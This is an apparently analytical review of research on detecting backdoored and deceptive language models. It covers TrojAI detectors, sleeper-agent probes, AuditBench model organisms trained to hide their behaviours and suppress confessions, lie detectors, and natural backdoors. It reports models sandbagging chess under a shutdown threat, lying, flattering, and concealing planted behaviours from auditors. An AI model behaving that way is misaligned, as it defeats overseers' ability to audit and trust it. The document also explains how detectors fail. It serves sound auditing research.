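Rounds 10 and 13 had the same task, but round 10's models all used one dataset and two architectures, while round 13 had several datasets and more architectures. Reese and colleagues say the narrower range in round 10 favoured classifiers trained on example models. A shortage of examples might also have contributed, since 121 models across three architectures is only about 40 each. But round 15 had about as many per architecture, and the classifier scored 0.97 there. The variety of datasets therefore seems a more likely cause, perhaps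 because differences between datasets changed the weights more than the backdoors did.

The backdoors in round 13 were detectable. The best method, ODSCAN, scored 0.93 using trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. ODSCAN had to run the model many times, but it looked for the behaviour itself.

A classifier that reads weights can also fail because of where a network stores its features, which has little to do with the backdoor or the recipe. Two networks trained from different random starting points may learn the same features but store them in different units, so the thousandth weight in one need not correspond to the thousandth weight in the other. The researchers therefore sorted the values within each block of weights. For models trained from random starting points, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44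 to 0.90 on traffic signs. For models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, positions do correspond, so sorting discarded useful information, and one group's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

### Detectors that coped with a change

The same weight classifier transferred well between triggers in a smaller experiment. The researchers trained 400 networks to classify pictures of clothing, using either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. The classifier had an AUC of up to 0.99 when it was fitted to models with one trigger and tested on models with the other.

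This shows that the classifier had not just memorised the effects of one trigger. However, a classifier that detected the training method would also have passed the test, because the researchers changed the trigger but kept the method. In both cases they trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pictures, using poisoned data for the models they labelled as backdoored. To tell whether the classifier detected the backdoor or the training method, they would have needed to plant the same backdoor in another way.

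The type of trigger can still affect detection, even though detectors transferred between these two image patterns. In TrojAI's seventh round, which used text models that pick out names, the better detectors caught 78% of the models with a single-character trigger but only 47% of those with one type of word trigger.

A detector that SRI developed for the lava task still worked after a different kind of change, when the agent's surroundings were randomised in round 16. It measures how slight changes in what the agent sees would alter its choice of action. Seeing lava makes a normal agent less likely to move towards it, but it did not have this effect on the backdoored agents in these tests. The detector's AUC was 0.99 in round 14 and 0.98 in round 16, without retuning. The weight classifier's AUC in round 16 was only 0.89, even though it had trained on models from that round. SRI's detector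 also learned from examples, but its features describe how the agent responds to its surroundings, which may be why they still worked in round 16.

Some detectors need no example models. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a general description of a type of trigger, such as a small patch somewhere in an image. It tries a random patch, measures how often the patch makes the model give the wrong answer, and then repeatedly alters the patch. It usually keeps changes that make the patch more effective, but sometimes accepts a worse patch to avoid getting stuck. If it finds a patch that works on nearly every image, it reports a backdoor.

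This program cannot misidentify a training recipe as a backdoor, because it does not learn from recipes or inspect the weights. It performed almost perfectly on several kinds of trigger, including patches, colour filters and warped images, but it can only find types of trigger that someone has described in advance. Searching is also much harder for large language models, where a trigger might be any phrase or even an abstract idea. Reese and colleagues consider existing methods computationally infeasible for these models.

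### Backdoors that barely work

NIST trained some models on poisoned data but left them out of the TrojAI competition because the backdoor did not work well enough. These models were trained in much the same way as the other poisoned models but had far less of the backdoor behaviour, so they also help to show whether a detector responds to the training or the behaviour.

In the question-answering round, a backdoor had to score above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 to qualify. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Reese and colleagues ran every detector submitted for the round on the rejected models, and for most detectors the AUC hardly fell, with a median drop of less than 0.05.

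They take this as a sign that the detectors had not overfitted to strong backdoors. It may be less reassuring for an auditor, because scores that barely change when the behaviour becomes much weaker are poor measures of that behaviour. The detectors could have responded to traces of poisoned training or to a partly learned backdoor, which an auditor would probably want to know about. Models whose backdoor had failed completely would have made a clearer test.

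Results differed in a later round with large language models. Four teams' best detectors scored a perfect 1.00 on the official test set, but on 12 models with less reliable backdoors their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. BAIT, a method that did well in the official tests, runs the model to search for the planted answer, which should work less often when the model gives that answer less often. The drop may therefore mean that some detectors were tracking the behaviour, although 12 models is a very small sample.

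### Lie detectors and unfamiliar lies

Detectors that score individual answers can also fail on new cases, even when nobody has retrained the model. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They asked a question neutrally to find out what a model believed, then asked again under some kind of pressure and looked for a contradiction, rather than training the models to lie.

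The researchers did this in 12 settings. In one, they told the model in the prompt that it would be shut down and deleted if its chess rating rose above a limit. The model chose the weaker of two moves and stuck with it when asked whether it was the best. In another, they used a few worked examples to teach the model that a star marks the correct answer, then put the star next to a wrong answer. The model picked that answer and justified its choice without mentioning the star.

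The researchers fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained each detector on half of the lie types and tested it on the other half. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, only slightly better than the model did without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more types of lie closed the gap.

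Detectors mostly transferred between settings that looked alike. A detector trained on a model falsely denying that it could make pictures out of text characters also did well on the chess lies, where the model again pretended to be less capable. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught a model hiding its abilities.

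Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting. This is plausible for the starred answers, because in the paper's example pair of transcripts, only the lie contains a star. If the rest of the data looked similar, a detector could have scored well just by detecting stars.

The training recipe cannot explain this failure, because the lies came from different prompts, not different training methods. But the mistake is similar. The setting predicted the label in the training data, as DPO did in Paul's data, but not in the new cases.

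Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, each of which suggests that the examples may not all show the same behaviour. A model may not have access to the real reason for its answer, in which case its false explanation is a guess rather than a lie. It may change its answer by reflex, for instance when a user disagrees. Or a role-play prompt may temporarily change what the model believes, so that it doesn't say anything it believes to be false. If some of the 12 settings produce lies and others produce confusion, even an ideal lie detector would seem to transfer badly.

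The labels were also unreliable. When the researchers had GPT-5 check them against the full record of each case, about a quarter changed. For one type of flattery, in which a model judges text differently when told that the text is its own, 46% changed. Some of the gap between 0.95 and 0.75 may therefore come from label errors in the test settings.

A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning. It could therefore recognise most of the labelled lies from the transcript without training on each setting. Some were very easy to recognise because the lying model's prompt openly told it to lie. The study tested only detectors that read the text and answer in words, so probes on activations might transfer better or worse.

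### Probes that caught sleeper agents

The best-known success for probes came in 2024, with models called sleeper agents. Researchers had trained these models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. Anthropic reported that simple probes could predict when such a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99.

The researchers built these probes without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They used pairs of short exchanges in which someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and the answer is yes in one and no in the other. They derived a direction from the difference between the two sets of activations, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

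Anthropic reports that probes built from the same generic pairs worked well across several base models, triggers and methods of training the sleeper agents, and for two behaviours, writing insecure code and insulting the user. This is some of the strongest evidence against the idea that detectors only recognise the training method, because the pairs did not distinguish one method from another and so the probes could not have learned a method from their labels.

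The training may still have made detection easy. Anthropic found that the models' activations clearly represented whether a prompt would set off the harmful behaviour, in a form a linear probe can read. Training a model to switch sharply between two modes could create such a signal. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have no comparable switch. Anthropic left open whether the technique would work on such models.

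One of TrojAI's experiments suggests that details of the training do matter for probes. The researchers built a separate probe for each backdoor in a set of language models, using the activations at the end of a prompt. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.998 when they had trained the model to give the planted answer immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the answer could come anywhere later in the text. The timing may explain the difference, since a model about to give the planted answer has probably begun to compute it, while one that will give it 30 words later may not have. Either way, testing a probe only on immediate answers would overstate its reliability.

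### Which failures point to the recipe?

A drop in accuracy is good evidence that a detector depends on the training recipe if the new models have the behaviour and differ from the old ones only in their training. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) come closest to this test in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They found that backdoor detectors often lose accuracy when an attacker trains a model more or less intensely than usual on the poisoned data. The decline in accuracy between TrojAI's second and third rounds probably has a similar cause.

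Paul's false alarms are evidence from the reverse case, where the recipe was present with little of the harm. They would be more convincing if Paul had also measured helpfulness. An auditor can learn much less from the AUC of 0.00, and repeating the test with steered adapters that can hold a conversation would be more useful than testing more broken ones.

Most of the other poor results have causes other than the training method. The weight classifier probably failed in round 13 because the datasets varied, and it failed on networks with different random starts because their units didn't match. The lie detectors faced unfamiliar situations and doubtful labels. Adding more training methods to the training set might therefore help a detector like Paul's, but not a lie detector that had learned to detect a star.

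## Does the way a test model is trained decide how easily an audit succeeds?

Researchers mostly test auditing tools on model organisms, so a training recipe that makes a hidden behaviour easy to find also makes the tools look better than they are. Several groups have trained models to have the same behaviour in different ways and then audited them. The recipe often made a large difference to how easily the audits succeeded, but which recipe produced the easiest models to audit depended on the behaviour and the tool.

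### Documents and demonstrations

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the AuditBench models with several recipes because they suspected that some recipes make auditing easier. Each of the 56 models is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

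The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted their behaviour when asked, which a deceptive model presumably would not do. The researchers therefore collected confessions with automated attacks and had another model rewrite them to remove the admission. They trained some models on the rewritten answers with SFT. They trained the rest with KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples, with the original confessions as the bad ones. Implanting each of the 14 behaviours in two ways and suppressing confessions in two ways produced 56 models.

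In each run, an investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and submitted ten guesses at its behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent completed 16 runs per model with each of 13 sets of tools.

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT against confession and 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with KTO, but these groups differ in both stages of training. Among models that had SFT against confession, the agent succeeded with ordinary chat alone in 40.2% of runs on document-trained models and about 34% on demonstration-trained ones. Adding tools that use the model's activations raised success on the document-trained models to 46.9% and left it almost unchanged on the demonstration-trained ones. On models trained with KTO, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Testing the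 tools on only one of these groups could therefore suggest that they help or that they hurt, depending on the group.

The most successful tool used no activations. A helper model wrote the openings of many texts, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had SFT against confession and 82.6% on those that had KTO. The tool's overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on demonstration-trained models. The difference is probably because the document-trained models had been trained to write documents about PRISM-4, so they reproduced that material when continuing a text.

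Something similar happened when the agent had models write the user's side of a conversation. The model that flattered Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. These users led the agent to the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on one document-trained version and 14 of 16 on one demonstration-trained version.

### Training text that leaks out

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, reports that some organisms repeat their training material even when auditors use no special tool. The team collected 18,584 completions from AuditBench's document-trained Qwen 14B models, a smaller set of models that accompanies the main one. They did not tell the models to act as PRISM-4, but 15.2% of the completions mentioned it or its fictional developer. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model cited PRISM-4's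 habit of offering personalised praise.

In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as a documented fact. That is about 3% of all completions, so an auditor who read 100 at random could expect about three to reveal the hidden behaviour. A model that had become deceptive on its own would have no such documents to repeat.

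The note also argues that many model organisms are damaged in more general ways. They followed instructions less well than their base models and had less consistent preferences, even when their scores on a standard knowledge test hardly fell. One AuditBench model was supposed to reason in a marked-off section before answering, but it did so correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

A member of the AuditBench team replied that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat format. The member added that the team had hardly used those models and that its main results came from Llama. The training probably explains the broken reasoning, but it does not explain the leaked documents. Text completion succeeded on the Llama models, which suggests that they leak too, though perhaps less often.

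Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong, because a model trained to flatter people or write poetically will naturally follow precise instructions less well, and predicting web text badly matters little in a chat assistant. On this view, the real problem is that the planted behaviours are too conspicuous for a hard test of auditing. That seems a fairer description of most of the evidence, but such conspicuous behaviours are still a serious problem for anyone comparing auditing tools.

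A third group reported similar leaks in many other public organisms. Its method generates many completions and ranks them by how much more likely they are under the organism than under a trusted reference model. Completions that reveal the behaviour often appear in the top 10 or 100. According to the group, an auditor with this tool succeeds 73% of the time on AuditBench.

### Matching the behaviour

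The gap between recipes in AuditBench may also come from how strongly each recipe taught the behaviour. Every model showed its behaviour more than the untrained Llama did, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not make the behaviour equally strong across recipes. Suppose one model mentions submarines in 80% of its answers about war and another in 30%. If an audit succeeds only on the first, the recipe may have mattered only because it taught the habit more thoroughly. If both models mention submarines 80% of the time and the audit still succeeds on only one, the difference must come from something else about how they were made.

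*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. It used two small base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and seven training recipes. Six recipes add the quirk after the model's ordinary training, through demonstrations, synthetic documents or DPO, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh adds the quirk during ordinary training. With some repeats, this made 61 models.

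For each quirk, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the number of training examples until the models showed it about equally often on a fixed type of prompt. Among the main OLMo models, the rates were 23% to 31% for cakes, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. They also checked that the models rarely showed the quirk on unrelated prompts.

They then tried to recover the quirks with four tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Activation steering exaggerates the difference between two models' activations, as in the Activation Difference Lens. The logit lens converts a model's internal activations into words, using the step that normally produces the output. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for what the later layers would have done. The main tests compared each organism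 with a version of its base model from before the DPO stage.

The table shows the logit lens results for the submarine quirk. The last column is the share of probability on words related to the quirk, at the layer where that share was highest.

| Recipe for the OLMo submarine models | How often the model showed the quirk | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| DPO within ordinary training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
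| DPO afterwards, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO afterwards | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The quirk rates are within six percentage points of each other, while the readings differ by a factor of 20. The model that showed the quirk most often had the weakest reading, so stronger behaviour cannot explain the differences in the readings.

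The training recipes ranked differently for other quirks. For Italian food, the model with the quirk in its ordinary training had the strongest logit-lens reading, at 2.4%, while the demonstration-trained models had about 0.1%, although readings this low may be partly noise. The ranking sometimes changed with the base model too. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the examples in a different order, the results changed much less than they did between recipes, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain all of this variation.

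The source of the examples also mattered. When the researchers retrained the submarine models on newly generated data, keeping the recipe and the quirk rate about the same, the quirk usually became harder to find. A label such as "DPO" or "demonstrations" therefore doesn't fully describe how a model was trained, even in a study that has matched the models' behaviour.

### Quirks from ordinary training and from other models

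Adding a quirk in a separate round of training is convenient, but a real model would be more likely to pick one up while being trained for something else. To imitate this, Szablewski and colleagues repeated OLMo's DPO stage, which uses about 378,000 pairs of answers, and rewrote or added pairs so that fewer than 2.5% of the total showed the quirk.

These integrated models had the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering on nearly every quirk, with both base models. The oracle identified their quirks 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for all the directly trained models. This is fairly good evidence that the usual separate round makes audits easier. It does not show how much easier, because the integrated models also had a lower learning rate than most of the others, and the researchers changed only one stage of ordinary training. A quirk learned earlier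 might be even harder to find.

They also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher's answers. The teachers were the organisms and some models that had only been prompted to show the quirk. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because hidden signals can pass traits between models that share one. The researchers again matched the quirk rates, this time between student and teacher.

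| Models | Activation oracle's success |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated models | 10.8% |
| Students of demonstration-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers with DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

Student models whose teachers were trained with ordinary DPO were at least as hard to audit as the integrated models, and took far fewer resources to make. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the text used to train test models has an unnatural style, which makes the models easier to detect. A student learns the quirk only from text in its teacher's normal style.

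All the students learned through SFT on example answers, as the demonstration-trained models did. Yet students of demonstration-trained teachers were about five times as easy to audit as students of DPO teachers. The teacher's training method must have had some effect on the student through the text of the teacher's answers alone. An auditor who knew only that a model had been through SFT would not know which of these results to expect.

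Distillation did not always make audits hard. The students of teachers that followed a prompt were relatively easy for the oracle to audit, but some also showed their quirk more often on unrelated prompts, so they are not a fair comparison.

### What a single rate leaves out

Szablewski and colleagues doubt that a single rate fully describes a behaviour. They call for more detailed behavioural checks and for tests of each quirk at several strengths. With the cake quirk, one model might get the oven temperature wrong every time it comes up, while another occasionally makes each of eight mistakes. Both could have a rate of 30%, but a tool might find the first model's quirk much more easily.

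In their own results, matching failed for two OLMo models that learned the submarine quirk from synthetic documents. Both showed the quirk on military prompts at about the same rate as the other submarine models, but they also showed it in 1% and 2% of their answers to unrelated prompts, compared with at most 0.4% for the others. An investigator that saw only ordinary answers could often work out the quirk, so the researchers left both models out of the main results.

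Models with equal quirk rates can also differ in general ability. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 19 of the lottery's OLMo models on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers in a conversation. The original OLMo scored 5.34. Among the cake models, the integrated one scored 5.59 and the one trained on demonstrations with mixed data scored 3.85. A damaged cake model answered some ordinary questions by repeating itself.

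Wang and colleagues therefore propose to check an organism on more than its planted behaviour, which should appear when the trigger is present and not otherwise. Their other measures compare it with its base model:

- **Knowledge and chat quality.** The organism should do about as well on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench.
- **Natural reasoning.** A judge sees examples of both models' solutions to maths problems and then guesses which model wrote a new one. It should be right only about half the time.
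- **Natural activations.** The Activation Difference Lens should not turn up words about the planted behaviour.

A model that fails the last check is probably too easy to audit. The effect of failing the others is less obvious.

### Damaged models can be harder to read

Side effects of training have mostly helped the auditor so far, by putting documents about PRISM-4 into a model's answers or words about baking into its activations. But damage to a model's general abilities may make an audit harder, because a model that can no longer explain itself gives an investigator less information, and its activations may contain fewer meaningful words.

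Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in Pando, an existing collection of test models that recommend whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. They took 80 models trained with SFT and used DPO to train a new version of each from the same base model, with the same rule. The original models scored 14% below the base model on MT-Bench, which measures chat quality, and the new versions recovered much of that loss. The judge recognised the original models' maths solutions about 77% of the time, but was right only 53% to 58% of the time for the new versions.

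An agent then tried to work out each rule from ten decisions and a tool's output, and a second agent used that answer to predict 90 other decisions. The logit lens's accuracy improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Changes in the four comparison measures explained 25% of the variation in how much its accuracy changed, beyond what the complexity of the rule's decision tree explained. In one model whose decisions depended mostly on car brand, brand names became more prominent in the logit lens after retraining, and accuracy rose from 56% to 76%.

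Comparing each model with its own retrained version was important because the models had learned rules that differed in complexity. Among the original 80, the more capable models were easier to audit with almost every tool. This was true even when the agent saw only ten decisions and never used the model, so the model's abilities could not have caused the correlation there. Simpler rules are easier to guess and also do less damage to a model's abilities when it learns them. The correlation disappeared once Wang and colleagues controlled for the complexity of the rules.

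The result is still limited to one tool, the logit lens. Of the nine methods tested, only the logit lens and circuit tracing, which maps how features inside a model affect one another, showed a significant link with the changes in validation scores, and leaving out a single model could make the link for circuit tracing disappear.

The 19 lottery models showed a similar pattern. Without a reference for comparison, the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with knowledge and 0.61 with chat quality. I would not put much weight on this.

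Szablewski and colleagues found that the logit lens used this way put less than 0.1% of its probability on related words for all of these models, and even the highest readings were no better than their noise estimate. DPO models also scored higher than SFT models on both abilities and the logit lens, so some other effect of DPO could explain the correlation.

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.1 8B one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They kept the 163 models whose bias was reliable and mostly limited to the relevant patients. The table shows how closely two abilities correlated with the share of bias-related words in the Jacobian lens, and how often the models mentioned the bias in their reasoning before a biased answer.

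| Bias | Models | Correlation with chat quality | Correlation with medical accuracy | Reasoning that mentions the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | +0.29 | +0.49 | 79% |
| Gender | 59 | −0.40 | +0.01 | 44% |
| Age | 43 | −0.49 | −0.33 | 9% |

More capable models revealed more about the race bias but often less about the other two. Because the direction of the relationship depends on the bias, validation scores are of little use to an auditor who doesn't yet know the bias, although Wang and colleagues conclude that they predict how much a tool will reveal. The link between validation measures and success in actual audits was even weaker. Of 60 correlations between these measures and an investigating agent's success, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was negative. The 163 models are also not fully independent, since 58 are scaled-down versions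 of other DPO models.

Whether a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning was a much better predictor, correlating at 0.79 with the success of an agent that could only ask questions. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational and do not claim that restoring a model's abilities makes it easier to audit. Still, the Pando result is a reason not to assume that artificial organisms always make auditing tools look better than they are. A tool that fails on a badly damaged organism might do better on an ordinary model.

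### Does mixing in unrelated data make a harder test?

Researchers often mix ordinary data into an organism's training to make it more realistic. The studies disagree about whether this hides the behaviour.

| Study | Data mixed in | What the researchers held constant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Up to 80,000 web texts, with 40,000 documents about false facts | The number of documents | The trace in the activations weakened and almost disappeared |
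| Szablewski and colleagues | Equal amounts of quirk data and web text or chat | How often the model showed the quirk | In eight tests with activation oracles, success fell in two, rose in two and hardly changed in four |
| Wang and colleagues, medical models | Equal amounts of bias data and chat | A minimum rate of biased answers | Activations already looked natural, and reasoning became less natural in all six comparisons |

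The first two results may be compatible. In Minder and colleagues' test, part of the trace may have faded because the model had learned less. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the quirk was equally common across their models, which could restore the trace. For example, their document-trained Italian-food model with mixed data was trained on about 576 quirk documents, while the unmixed one was trained on 224 at half the learning rate. About 36% of their mixing data for demonstrations and DPO was duplicates, which may also have affected the results.

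Different tools are probably not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues applied their activation measure, which is similar to Minder and colleagues' method, to the document-trained lottery models. Mixing cut the share of decoded words related to Italian food from 4.6% to 0.3%, but for cakes the share was slightly higher with mixing (25.2% versus 22.5%). Among the distilled students, mixing lowered the oracle's success by 17.4 percentage points when the teacher had learned from demonstrations but raised it by 9.8 points when it had learned from documents.

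Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is a specific reason to do so. They prefer to train with DPO and then shrink the adapter's effect by using W + qBA with q below 1. In one model with the age bias, reducing q to 0.8 moved the model closer to its base model and left the rate of biased answers about the same.

They object that chat data leaves marks of its own. When one chat collection was mixed into the training data, 11.1% of the models' maths solutions contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% of the base model's. The reasoning of models trained only on the chat data, with no medical bias, was about as unnatural as that of the mixed models. If every biased model in a detector's training set had been trained on mixed data and no harmless one had, the detector could score well by looking for bullet points.

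## Do benchmark labels record what a model does or what it was trained on?

To score a detector, researchers need labels for which test models have the behaviour. In most benchmarks, these labels record what the makers tried to train into each model. A model is labelled backdoored, for example, because someone put poisoned examples in its training data. A detector that picks up only on how a model was trained can therefore get a perfect score, while one that picks up only on behaviour is marked wrong whenever a model's behaviour differs from what its makers intended.

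They disagree when training fails to produce the intended behaviour, and also when a model picks up a behaviour that nobody trained.

### Training that did not take

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, wanted to try a new auditing method on AuditBench. They first checked whether 13 of its smaller models, built on Qwen 14B, actually showed the behaviours in their labels. They had preregistered two criteria, meaning that they fixed them in advance:

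- On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, the model must show it in more than 50% of its answers.
- The model must show it clearly more often than the original Qwen does. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference must exceed 20 percentage points.

Seven models passed, including one that invents references about AI safety and one that defends the dignity of household objects. The labels of the six that failed were flattery, agreeing with users' mistakes, self-promotion, favouring Russia's interests, writing reward functions that an AI could exploit, and hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

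Suppose a benchmark labels all 13 models positive and adds 13 ordinary models as negatives, none of which meets the criteria. One detector flags exactly the models that meet the criteria, and another flags exactly the models that went through AuditBench's training. The table shows how each detector would score under two answer keys.

| Detector | Answer key | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUC |
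|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect for behaviour | Training | 54% (7 of 13) | 0% | 0.77 |
| Perfect for training | Training | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Perfect for behaviour | Behaviour | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Perfect for training | Behaviour | 100% | 32% (6 of 19) | 0.84 |

A developer using the usual key would discard the behaviour detector and keep the other one. A detector that reached 90% sensitivity on this key without false positives would have to use something besides the behaviour, at least as the two criteria define it.

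A model can fail the criteria and still have learned something. A model that went from never showing a behaviour to showing it 45% of the time would fail. So would a model that showed it 90% of the time if the original Qwen already did so 75% of the time. The second case might explain the results for flattery and agreeing with mistakes, which are common faults in chat assistants. Other behaviours are subtle by design, and a judge reading one answer at a time could easily miss a slight preference for Russia.

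Sheshadri and colleagues, who built AuditBench, had earlier reported that the Qwen models do display their hidden behaviours. They generated 50 scenarios for each model, held short conversations with it, and had a language model score how strongly it showed the behaviour. The two checks used different prompts, judges and pass marks, so both results can be right.

The system prompt can affect how often a model shows a behaviour it was trained to have. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to print a marker when it recognises a test. The model printed the marker less often without a particular system prompt, and the researchers concluded that they needed this prompt to bring out the behaviour reliably.

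So the 7 of 13 is a pass rate for one set of prompts at one threshold. It is also weak evidence about AuditBench's main models, which are built on the larger Llama. But it shows that an AuditBench label can be a poor predictor of how a model will answer a reasonable set of test prompts.

### How limited-parameter fine-tuning works

The method that Kane and colleagues wanted to try rests on the idea that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. The auditor fine-tunes the model on a few hundred blatant examples, but lets training change only a random fraction p of the adjustable weights, usually between 3% and 25%. At intervals, a language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. The auditor then divides this score by the score after training with all the weights free:

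R = score with fraction p ÷ score with all weights

A value near 1 means that the restriction had little effect. The auditor compares R with its value for other models or for other behaviours in the same model. The restriction is essential to this comparison because every model learns the behaviour if it can use all the weights, and no model learns anything with too few.

Kane and colleagues began with five organisms of their own, which misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. Each organism had a control model trained to answer the same prompts properly. The researchers could not tell the organisms from the controls using ten standard attacks, with 100 answers each. Limited fine-tuning let them tell the models apart in all five pairs, and usually worked best when it changed 3% to 10% of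 the weights.

It also separated the seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen, most clearly at 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights. The examples here were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and urged companies to release powerful AI quickly.

This result is weaker evidence than the five pairs because the original Qwen had not been through AuditBench's training. The AuditBench models may have learned faster because of something else in that training. The five controls had been through similar fine-tuning, although on about half as many examples. Running the method on the six rejected models would also have been useful. If they too had learned faster than Qwen, the method might be responding to past training, or to a tendency too weak to pass the behaviour check.

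The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. It learned to do so openly with 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights, while two comparison models did not. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. With 5% of the weights, its R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

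An auditor would still need to guess the behaviour before writing the examples, and the method does not reveal what triggers that behaviour. Kane and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept and did not establish its error rates.

### Backdoors that seldom fire

TrojAI's organisers avoided many doubtful labels by testing backdoors before putting models in the competition, but this took a lot of resources. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in the official datasets and 28,235 left over, some because they missed the standard for release and others because they were surplus.

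Most detectors in the question-answering round did almost as well on leftover models whose backdoors fell short of the required score of 0.75. That is a good result if the label records poisoned training, but if it records whether a backdoor meets the competition's standard, any flag on these models is a false positive.

For a user, 0.75 is a strange threshold. If a model's trigger works 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, an attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Reese and colleagues make a similar point about models with many users. Labeling such a model "clean" would therefore be worse than labeling it by how it was trained.

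In the language-model round, the best detectors' scores varied much more on the leftover models, but "low success" also meant something different. A model entered the official set only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. In the 12 leftover models, every trigger fell short of that, so some of their backdoors could still have worked on most attempts. The worst detector's drop to near guessing may therefore have had little to do with missing behaviour.

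### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can learn a shortcut from ordinary data, such as recognising cows by the grass that appears in most photographs of them. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs and has learned that a football pitch means a school. Someone who wanted to disguise a military base could build a pitch on it. The pitch then works like a backdoor trigger, although nobody tampered with the model. Researchers call this a natural trojan or natural backdoor.

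In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for natural backdoors, meaning ones nobody planted. Guided by 20 known kinds of planted backdoor, they found 315 natural ones, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image model assign about 94% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the rating of 90% of the test reviews from positive to negative. Tao and colleagues attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data.

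Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 backdoors. On a benchmark that labelled all 56 models clean, missing backdoors would improve a scanner's score. Tao and colleagues' own detectors would have a false positive rate of 100% on that benchmark, even though every backdoor they reported had a working trigger.

To look for natural trojans, TrojAI researchers selected the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified as poisoned. Over the first 12 rounds, these were 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%, with most rounds between 4% and 14%. The researchers then compared the training settings of these models with those of equally sized random groups of clean models to see whether the misclassified ones had anything in common.

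In several rounds, but not all, the suspect models had training details in common. They had often been through stronger adversarial training, and in the fifth round half of them were trained on one of 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. The models may have learned exploitable shortcuts from the reviews. Alternatively, the detectors may have performed poorly on models trained on those reviews, in which case the flags were ordinary errors caused by the models' provenance. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

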